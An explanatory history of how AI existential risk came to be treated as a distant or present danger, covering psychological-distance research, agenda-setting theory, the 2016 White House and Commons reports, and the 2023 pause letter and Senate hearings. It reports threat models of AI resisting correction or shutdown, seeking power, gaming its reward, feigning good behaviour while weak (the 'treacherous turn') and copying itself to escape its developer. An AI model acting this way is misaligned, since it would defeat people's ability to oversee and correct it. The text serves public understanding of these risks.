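# How AI Risk Came to Be Treated as a Distant or a Present Danger

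## What it means to call a risk distant

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, programming or planning. Since about 2014, scientists, philosophers and some of the people who build AI have warned that far more capable versions could escape human control or help someone kill vast numbers of people. For years, most politicians, civil society groups and much of the public considered this a remote worry. They already had nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to think about, and AI was raising more immediate questions about jobs and discrimination. From 2023 on, some governments began to hold summits, set up institutes and write laws with the warning in mind, though older concerns remained influential.

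### The warning, and the fears beside it

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who warn of it usually have one of two routes in mind. The first is catastrophic misuse, in which people use an AI system they control to do something terrible, such as designing a pathogen. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct the system.

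The basic argument that people could lose control of AI starts with training, which gives developers only indirect influence over the goals a system ends up pursuing. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, and very hard to reach if the system is shut down. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gather power and resist correction. If it were a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, people might be unable to stop it.

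Philosophers call the middle step instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) ranks it among the two most central arguments for AI existential risk. The other is the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace. The paper challenges recent versions of the power-seeking argument and contends that governments' level of concern requires a correspondingly strong case.

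No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind. The case that one could rests on reasoning like the above, on trends, and on tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The risk is therefore speculative, a term that describes the kind of evidence and leaves open whether the danger is real.

The risk of an AI catastrophe competes for attention with two other groups of fears. The first is global threats that governments already work on. The extinction statement of May 2023, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) quotes, calls for AI to be treated as one of these, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The second is harm that AI already causes, or that many people say it causes, through biased decisions, false information, fraud, surveillance and lost work. Michael Frank, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies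 (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the spread of AI through the economy and society was inevitable, with bias and job displacement among the risks, whereas "rogue AI" might never materialise.

### How the older threats came to count

Governments had evidence of what nuclear weapons could do before they set up institutions to control them. In August 1945 two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which left no doubt that the weapon worked. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept those inspections, and the agency's members approve a budget for them every year. A full nuclear exchange has never happened, so the fear of one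 is also partly an extrapolation, but it is based on the destruction of two cities.

Pandemics have a longer record of disaster, and the 1918 influenza alone killed tens of millions of people. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. In 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak, its members adopted new International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing an event that could become an international emergency. A separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, bans germ weapons. People who warn about AI misuse can therefore draw on institutions that already exist. CSIS noted that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a lower computing threshold for mandatory reporting for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. There was no comparable treaty or inspectorate for loss of control.

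Climate change is the closest parallel, because measurements came before any disaster that everyone would attribute to it. In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began recording carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and the readings rose year after year. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to assess the science, and signed a framework convention in 1992. The convention brought annual conferences, national emissions inventories and paid staff to compile them. So governments can act on a trend, but this trend was in a physical quantity that any laboratory could check. AI researchers have no agreed measure of how close a system is to escaping control.

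### Four meanings of "distant"

A politician who calls AI takeover a distant risk could mean any of four things. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, the psychologists Trope and Liberman (2010) say people measure distance from themselves, here and now. An event can be distant in time, in space, in social distance (it happens to people unlike me) or in hypotheticality (it may not happen at all). Ohio State University's *A Brief Introduction to Construal Level Theory* summarizes these as when, where, to whom and whether.

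The four are logically independent, so climate researchers try to ask about them separately. The survey behind *Emotional reactions to climate change*, which covered France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, had one question on when the respondent's country would start to feel the effects, another on whether the impact would fall on "people like me", and another on whether other countries would bear most of it. The answers to the first ranged from "we are already feeling the effects" through 10, 25, 50 and 100 years to "never", so the question about timing also measured whether respondents expected any effects at all.

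The same slip between meanings is easy to make with AI, and it matters because each claim calls for a different reply. Suppose a minister calls AI risk distant. If she means distant in time, and has 2070 in mind, a credible forecast of 2032 would be news to her. She might instead mean distant in place. As Frank observed, most of the companies that control the technology seem to be based in the United States, Britain or China, and a legislator anywhere else can reasonably think that regulating it is someone else's job. If she means that it will not happen at all, no forecast of dates will persuade her, and the argument has to be about mechanisms and tests.

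The social sense of "distant" is the one people notice least. Vice President Kamala Harris raised it in her speech at the US embassy in London in November 2023, when she asked about an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" She was asking whose catastrophe counts, without taking a position in that question on when extinction might happen or how likely it is.

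CSIS's account of that week's summit describes rogue AI as a "theoretical" risk and part of a "long-term" agenda, and reports that delegates viewed current systems as "relatively easily controlled". "Theoretical" concerns whether the risk will occur, "long-term" concerns when, and the remark about current systems does not cover later ones. Researchers who study press coverage often keep only one of the four meanings of distance. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), on Swedish coverage after ChatGPT, classified articles by time, according to whether they stressed short-term risk, long-term risk or neither.

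Calling a risk distant does not establish that distance explains inaction. Trope and Liberman's theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly, and that this shapes their preferences and behaviour. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the first of these claims with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Each participant considered actions that were either near or far in time, place, social distance or likelihood, and chose between descriptions of an action's purpose and of its concrete steps. Choosing the purpose more often would indicate more abstract thinking.

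Participants from the other experiments did feel a difference between the near and far versions, rating them about one to two standard deviations apart. But distance hardly changed how abstractly people thought. The effect of time was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment, and the effect of place was 0.04, compared with 0.55. The effect of likelihood was 0.03. Social distance had an effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted, at −0.27, but this disappeared when the researchers corrected for the fact that the abstract answers also sounded nicer. They did not test whether abstraction affects behaviour, but if distance barely changes abstraction, it cannot change behaviour much by that route.

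Evidence from climate research is more mixed. In a literature review, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) found that most people already see climate change as current and close by, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead them to act. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries, in which reducing distance did more than any of the ten other interventions to raise belief that climate change threatens society. Both findings can be right, since people may become more convinced of the threat without acting on it.

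There is less evidence about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see nothing in the story that relates to them. Several of the co-authors work for campaign and policy groups, so they have experience of the problem but also a stake in the answer. The four senses therefore help clarify what someone means by "distant", but they are much less useful for explaining why that person does nothing.

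### Worry, salience and the agenda

Suppose a voter tells a pollster that she is very worried about AI. A month later, another pollster asks her to name the country's most important problem, and she says prices. Her representative drafts no legislation on AI. A campaigner could cite her first answer as proof of public demand for action, while an opponent could cite her second as proof that nobody cares.

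Concern, salience, elite attention and the regulatory agenda are different measures of how a risk is treated. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk when surveyed. Salience is how readily they think of it unprompted and how important they consider it relative to other problems. Elite attention is the time, statements and resources that politicians, officials and leading media give to an issue. It lies between the public and the regulatory agenda, which is the set of issues on which a government is drafting, passing or enforcing rules.

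Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, shows how the first two answers fit together. An issue is important to a voter if she gives it weight when she judges politicians. It is a problem if there is a gap between what she wants and what she gets. An important problem needs both, so Wlezien multiplies them. In its simplest form, for voter *i* and issue *j*:

$$IP_{ij} = b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|$$

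Here *b* is the weight she puts on the issue (her weights add up to 1), *S* is what she wants, and *Q* is current policy or the current state of affairs. Her "most important problem" is simply the issue with the largest product. With invented numbers, and gaps on a scale from 0 to 10, she might look like this:

| Issue | Weight | Gap | Product | Product if prices ease (gap of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
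| Prices | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Healthcare | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AI | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

AI has the widest gap of the three, and that gap is probably close to what she reports as worry, but prices still rank far above AI as her most important problem. In the last column AI becomes her top problem, although nothing about AI has changed and she is no more worried than before. Wlezien argues that answers to the "most important problem" question depend on every other issue in the country as well. Asking about the most important *issue* instead does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the two wordings in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* and got strikingly similar answers.

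Real surveys show the same split. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked American voters about AI directly, and 44% called it very important to their vote. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lets people answer in their own words. Its September 2026 results did not list AI and put computers and technology at 1%. The environment, including climate change, was also at 1%, and disease was lower. Yet both issues have had agencies, treaties and budgets for decades. Once an issue has an institution, people are employed to work on it whether or not voters bring it up, so low salience alone cannot explain why the representative drafts nothing.

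### How an issue gets onto the agenda

The best-known account of how issues reach the political agenda comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it along with later revisions. Kingdon describes three streams that run through a political system more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. An issue has a chance of reaching the agenda when the three meet in a brief "policy window", often with help from a policy entrepreneur, someone who has been waiting with a proposal. Later scholars added that a second window has to open before the proposal becomes law, and that bargaining and vetoes matter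 more at that stage.

This gives a way to compare governments that heard the same warning and responded differently. We can ask what made officials see a problem (an accident, a test result, a letter from scientists), who had a workable proposal ready, and what was happening in politics at the time. The voter's representative may share the voter's worry but have no bill to support. The influence of public attention also varies by topic. Signé reports research by Schiff in which attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress when people discussed AI's economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

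Kingdon wrote that problems "need a little push". *During Disaster* (2021) quotes his list of possible pushes: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. By that standard, a president's unsettling experience with a chatbot over a weekend counts as a push. Thomas Birkland, who studied such moments systematically, argued in 2018 that the original idea of a focusing event was too broad. In the narrower sense, the term means a sudden, visible incident that moves an issue up the agenda.

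Even then, a policy window may not open. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated their field. But the effect depends on whether the public is already interested, whether causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. In his book *After Disaster*, Birkland credits outrage over the visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island had less tangible effects, came during an already polarised debate, and led to less change. On Birkland's account, an incident in which an AI system escaped its controls inside a company's servers would be more like Three Mile Island, because there would be nothing to photograph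 and experts could argue for months over whether to blame the system, its instructions or a careless setup.

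## The warnings of 2014–2016 and the official reply

In the first public wave of warnings about AI, newspapers reported an argument that a book and a few very famous people had spread. No accident had prompted the warnings. In 2014 the most impressive systems labelled photographs and played old video games, and none had escaped anyone's control.

### Who gave the warning

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a machine could be far cleverer than any person and still pursue something worthless. In his best-known example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once nobody can stop it. Whatever its goal, a weak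 system has a reason to cooperate, because people would correct it if it misbehaved. If Bostrom is right, good behaviour in early tests is poor evidence of how a system will behave later.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and that he was inclined to favour regulatory oversight. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In an article earlier that year, Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016),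 a report by the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, later quoted that line.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and others had founded the year before, published an open letter on AI. Thousands of people signed it, including Hawking, Musk, Russell and the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought. They asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or propose anything for governments to decide. They also did not ask anyone to stop work, as the signatories of the pause letter would in 2023. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could therefore sign without embarrassment, which helps explain why so many people signed.

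### Overpopulation on Mars

The groups that spoke for AI researchers were mostly unimpressed by these warnings. In 2016 the White House invited public comments on AI, and *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects those that dealt with long-term risk. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to control superhuman AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main scholarly society for AI, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, which "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines" had been promoting. A second professional group complained about "celebrity non-experts". This description fits Hawking and Musk better than Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

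The reply that people remember came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 he told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He was still using the comparison a year later, as Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported. In a written version, Ng, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". His reasoning in the interview goes roughly like this:

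1. The software that developers write today offers no realistic path to AI that turns evil, and human-level AI will need quite different ideas.
2. Evil AI may therefore be hundreds or thousands of years away.
3. Nobody can work productively on a problem that far off.
4. A bigger worry is that machines will displace workers faster than industrialisation did.
5. So researchers should leave evil AI alone for now.

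Early work on a distant danger can still be useful, depending on how long the work takes. White House staff cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. If human-level AI arrived that year and reliable methods of control took 25 years to develop, work begun in 2016 would finish a year late, even though it had started 24 years ahead.

Ng had a better point, which was that he did not know what to work on. Effort spent on an imaginary machine can easily be wasted effort. But by the summer of 2016 other people did have a list. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sent the White House four topics that it called "shovel ready":

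- overseeing a system when feedback is scarce
- keeping it from resisting interruption
- stopping it from gaming its reward
- working out what its users want

Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had published a similar list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. X, Google's sister company, told the White House that these were the right challenges for anyone who wanted safer products. All this work concerned learning systems, the kind of AI that Ng was building.

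Ng also thought the worry was about machines becoming conscious and malicious. The US Chamber of Commerce likewise told the White House that fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient. But Bostrom's paperclip maker would be dangerous just by being very good at pursuing the wrong goal, even without consciousness or malice.

Russell answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that a better comparison than overpopulation on Mars would be a plan to move the human race there with no thought for what people would breathe when they arrived. Overpopulation develops slowly and visibly, without anyone trying to cause it, whereas AI companies are spending heavily to build more capable systems. Russell added that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty years, nobody would tell them it was too soon to worry.

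On timing, Russell liked to tell the story of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story proves only that a confident expert can be wrong, and AI experts have often made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main White House document of the period, cites a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years. This poor record gave Ng good reason to distrust short forecasts, but it doesn't support a forecast of "hundreds of years" either.

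In September 2016, a panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence took a milder position. Its members considered how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030. They saw no imminent threat to humankind and observed that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own. Their conclusion did not contradict Bostrom, who had not claimed that the threat was imminent.

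### 12 October 2016

The White House and the Commons committee both published their reports on 12 October 2016. *Wired* put an interview with President Barack Obama online the same day. According to MIT News, he and the head of the MIT Media Lab discussed AI in connection with subjects from cybersecurity to *Star Trek*.

White House staff defined general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". They thought it was at least decades away, and the cover letter calls it "very unlikely" within 20 years. They also addressed the warning that people could lose control of superintelligent machines and, at worst, go extinct. They concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

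Their reason was that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities. This is a stronger argument than Ng's because it does not depend on the danger being centuries away. It holds as long as the useful measures are cheap and have other benefits, but not once someone proposes a measure that makes sense only if the danger is real, such as licences for the most capable systems. Staff did recommend that officials watch for milestones on the way to general AI and that companies keep the government informed, but they did not say what anyone should do when a milestone was reached.

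MIRI, one of those who had given the warning, called the outcome "very promising" because the White House had acknowledged the debate and endorsed long-term research. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was less happy. The White House had noted that many people compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that officials knew this comparison was too modest but did not want to alarm the public. Newspaper readers were told more simply, in the headline on Mlot (2016), *White House*, not to worry about killer robots.

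Obama called general AI "a reasonably long way away" and said he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. In remarks quoted by MIRI, he added that some prudence was in order and that it made sense to look for benchmarks that would show general AI approaching. If it took three or five decades, he expected his generation's children or grandchildren to see it coming and work out what to do. This reasoning assumes that progress will be gradual and visible, and that people will still have time to act once they see it. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an argument against relying on this, since a system that behaves well to avoid correction gives no such warning.

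In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had opened its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. People who worried about extinction were well represented. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists Bostrom's institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute among four bodies that sent joint evidence. They suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s.

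The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but they singled out verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety for serious attention, and thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". They quoted Hawking's sentence about the worst mistake ever in their introduction, to illustrate a continuing debate about whether general AI is possible. The interim chair, Tania Mathias, said in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*.

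### What officials acted on instead

Officials had much more to work with on other AI issues. The two October reports describe roughly this:

| Issue | What officials could point to | What they did or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Economists' analysis that automation would hit low-wage work hardest | A second White House report within months |
| Bias | A risk-scoring tool that some judges used and that appeared racially biased; a Google photo app that labelled black people as gorillas | More testing and transparency |
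| Self-driving cars | Vehicles already on trial, and a human record of about one death per 100 million miles to match | US federal guidance with a 15-point safety assessment; a British plan to extend compulsory motor insurance |
| Weapons | Decades of partly autonomous weapons | A single US policy in preparation; UN talks, where Britain doubted the value of new rules |
| Loss of control | Arguments and expert surveys | Long-term research, and a watch for milestones |

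Jobs got the most attention. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed in December. According to TOP500, it included a case study in which self-driving vehicles threatened the work of 2.2 to 3.1 million American drivers. Ng had been warning about job loss since January 2015, when InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reported his view that the worst case was mass unemployment. But Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, said his biggest worry was that there was not enough AI.

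Autonomous weapons were an unusual case because some of the people who warned about superintelligence also warned about these weapons, and presented them as near. In *What if*, Russell (2015) answered the question of what happens if machines advance beyond their creators' control, and he began with robots that select and attack targets by themselves. Conn (2015), in *From CNN*, recorded that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, began his list of concerns with the claim that "killer robots are near". Because the phrase "killer robots" covered both dangers, anyone who laughed at it could dismiss weapons that armies were close to building along with a superintelligence that nobody knew how to build.

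Loss of control had produced no victim, no near miss and no measurement that got worse each year. The best-known system of 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March but could only play Go. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told the White House that without "any quantifiable risk" officials should not discuss AI in alarming terms. This objection was harder to answer because Bostrom had argued that a dangerous system would look safe until late, so a run of well-behaved systems could not count against his view. To an official, that can look like a theory no evidence could refute. Some evidence might have helped, such as a test of whether a capable system behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, but the systems needed to produce it did not exist yet.

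### The forecasts ten years on

White House staff had asked researchers how to tell that general AI was getting close. The researchers suggested three signs: one system would handle a wider range of loosely structured tasks, one method would replace many, and learning would carry over from one task to the next. For the last of these, staff imagined a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and then quickly picked up Chinese–French translation or Russian poetry. In late 2026 ordinary chatbots can do all of this and also write software. Physical work is the exception. Staff gave the example of a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person, and robots are still well short of that.

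Progress also came from expanding narrow systems, though the staff had written that attempts to reach general AI this way had made "little headway". Language models began as narrow systems that predicted the next word in a text, and much of their general ability came from making them larger and training them on more data. Machine translation has also closed most of its gap with human translation. Ng had cited that gap as proof that human learning was very different from machine learning, because systems that had read nearly every parallel Chinese and English text still translated far worse than people.

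Researchers disagree about whether today's frontier models meet the 2016 definition of general AI, and the 20-year forecast runs until 2036, so it could still prove correct. "Hundreds of years" is much harder to defend. Faster progress weakens the case for leaving the problem to later generations, but it does not show that advanced systems will escape control, so Ng could have been wrong about the timing and still right to be calm. Language models reached several of the milestones within about seven years of Obama's interview, and nobody in 2016 had decided what a government should do when that happened.

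## The open letters of 2023 and the governments that answered them

On 30 November 2022 the Californian company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, a group of researchers and business people gave governments a definite proposal for what to do, which nobody had done in 2016.

### What the pause letter asked for

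The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and released on 29 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked legislators for other measures, including new regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

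Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed how narrow the request was. Companies could keep selling the systems they had already released, and most research could continue. Only a handful of companies had the computing power to train systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The reasons for a pause were much broader than the request. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the news with falsehoods, automate away all the jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace them, and whether anyone should risk losing control of civilisation. Someone who cared only about propaganda could therefore sign alongside someone who feared extinction. This breadth must have helped attract signatures, but it also let politicians choose which fear to address.

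Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Some of the early names were false. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was listed but said he had not signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that would have had to stop, did not sign.

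### The White House briefing of 30 March

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought a six-month pause was far too short and refused to sign the letter. In an article for *TIME* on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. He wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised this line at the White House press briefing, according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. Another reporter had just asked whether President Biden would throw the first pitch at a baseball game that season, calling it "not a life-or-death question".

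Doocy began with the pause letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, said that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released in October 2022, already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The Blueprint is a set of non-binding principles on matters such as discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. It was aimed at faulty and intrusive software rather than systems that resist human control.

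Doocy then quoted the line about everyone dying, attributing it to an expert from MIRI without mentioning Yudkowsky or *TIME*. He asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that it "does not sound good". The room laughed. "It sounds crazy," he went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre called his delivery "quite something" and returned to the "comprehensive process", a phrase she used five times in the exchange. She thanked him for the drama before moving on.

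*Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), in the *Independent*, put her laughter in the headline, but the laugh may not mean much. Doocy had phrased his question as a joke, and Jean-Pierre also said that the administration was taking the issue "very seriously". Still, the request for regulation got an answer about policy, while the prediction that everyone would die got a laugh, although both came from people worried about the same technology. Doocy's last question was whether Biden feared that AI could become self-aware, which confused the risk from AI with consciousness, as the US Chamber of Commerce had done in 2016.

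On 4 April, a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be." He had just told his science advisers that social media showed the harm a powerful technology could do without safeguards.

### Hinton leaves Google

In 2016 the professional societies had attributed fear of superintelligence to celebrities and people from other fields. That claim became much harder to make on 1 May 2023, when the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and LeCun for the work on neural networks that underlies systems like ChatGPT. He said he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

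In the interviews that followed, Hinton argued that a large language model has far fewer connections than a human brain yet holds much more general knowledge, so its way of learning might be better than ours. He added that thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them immediately, which people cannot do. These arguments are about how capable AI may become and don't show that it will act against people. LeCun, who knew the technology just as well, remained unconvinced. But Hinton gave the warning more standing, because politicians who rejected it could no longer say that all the experts did too.

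### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Two weeks later a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long criticized claims about what AI can do and had signed the pause letter. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice.

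Blumenthal then listed harms that "we've seen" already: disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). "Perhaps the biggest nightmare", he said, was a new industrial revolution that would put millions of people out of work.

When his turn came to ask questions, Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier written statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's survival. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of "the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked whether Altman shared the concern.

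The sentence comes from a February 2015 blog post in which Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He was writing about human extinction, not jobs. He wrote that an engineered virus was a more certain danger than superhuman AI but was unlikely to kill everyone, whereas the AI could. Like Bostrom, he thought the AI could do so without being evil.

At the hearing Altman let the mistake stand. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that he was optimistic about the jobs of the future. Montgomery followed him "on the jobs point" and described IBM's training courses. Marcus also talked about employment, but then said he did not think it was Altman's worst fear, and objected that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

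When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not name one. CNN (2023) quoted his reply as one about jobs. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, an online post, noted in brackets that Altman had not corrected the misunderstanding.

Blumenthal read out the words about humanity's existence accurately and without hostility, then matched them to job losses, the largest frightening effect of AI that he already believed in. There was also evidence for job losses. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said they were not "speculative", because IBM had announced that AI might replace 7,800 of its posts. Senators also know what to propose about unemployment. It is harder to tell why Altman went along with this. He may have been polite, reluctant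 to discuss extinction on television, or keen to talk about something on which he had good news.

Besides talking about jobs, many senators compared AI with another familiar problem, social media, which Congress had failed to regulate. They proposed the remedies they wished they had used then, such as labels, transparency and liability. Altman told Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, that the comparison was tempting but that "this is not social media". Hawley preferred to let people sue, which could deter a company from giving out bad medical advice but would be less useful against a catastrophe that left nobody alive to bring a case.

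John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, came closest to stating the warning. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, intentionally or not, use AI "to kill all of us", and asked what rules they would make. Montgomery proposed transparency and rules for the riskiest uses. Marcus wanted a monitoring agency, money for safety research, and a safety review before release like the one for new drugs.

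Only Altman took up the hypothesis directly. He proposed independent audits, an agency to license the most capable models, and tests for dangerous capabilities, including whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He later told Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, that the ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for licensing. Altman had turned Kennedy's assumption, which sounded like a film plot, into something an inspector could check, and he could presumably have done the same with Blumenthal's question.

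The pause itself got little sympathy. Hawley asked all three witnesses about it. Marcus said that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally" and wanted limits on releasing models to 100 million people, rather than on research. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he thought the letter took the wrong approach, because what mattered was whether a model passed safety tests, and nobody knew what should happen when the six months ran out. Blumenthal said, "The world won't wait." Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, said, "Nobody's pausing," and pointed out that there was no enforcement body. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic.

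Near the end, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate, but added that more capable systems might not be very far off. Blumenthal then said he had talked to Altman privately and agreed that the danger might be "closer than a lot of people appreciate". Blumenthal had taken extinction to mean unemployment that morning, although he had evidently already heard about a worse danger in private.

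Ten weeks later, at the subcommittee's hearing of 25 July, Blumenthal spent more time on the subject. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists the witnesses as Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bengio had signed both of that spring's public warnings. Amodei told the senators that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out a large biological attack. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reproduces his opening remarks, in which he said the future was "not science fiction or fantasy". He had used nearly the same words in May when talking about chatbots that did homework and wrote newspaper columns.

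### Downing Street names the threat

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They did not say how likely existential threats were or how soon they might come. A head of government had now joined in naming them as a risk, less than two months after a roomful of people in Washington had laughed at the idea.

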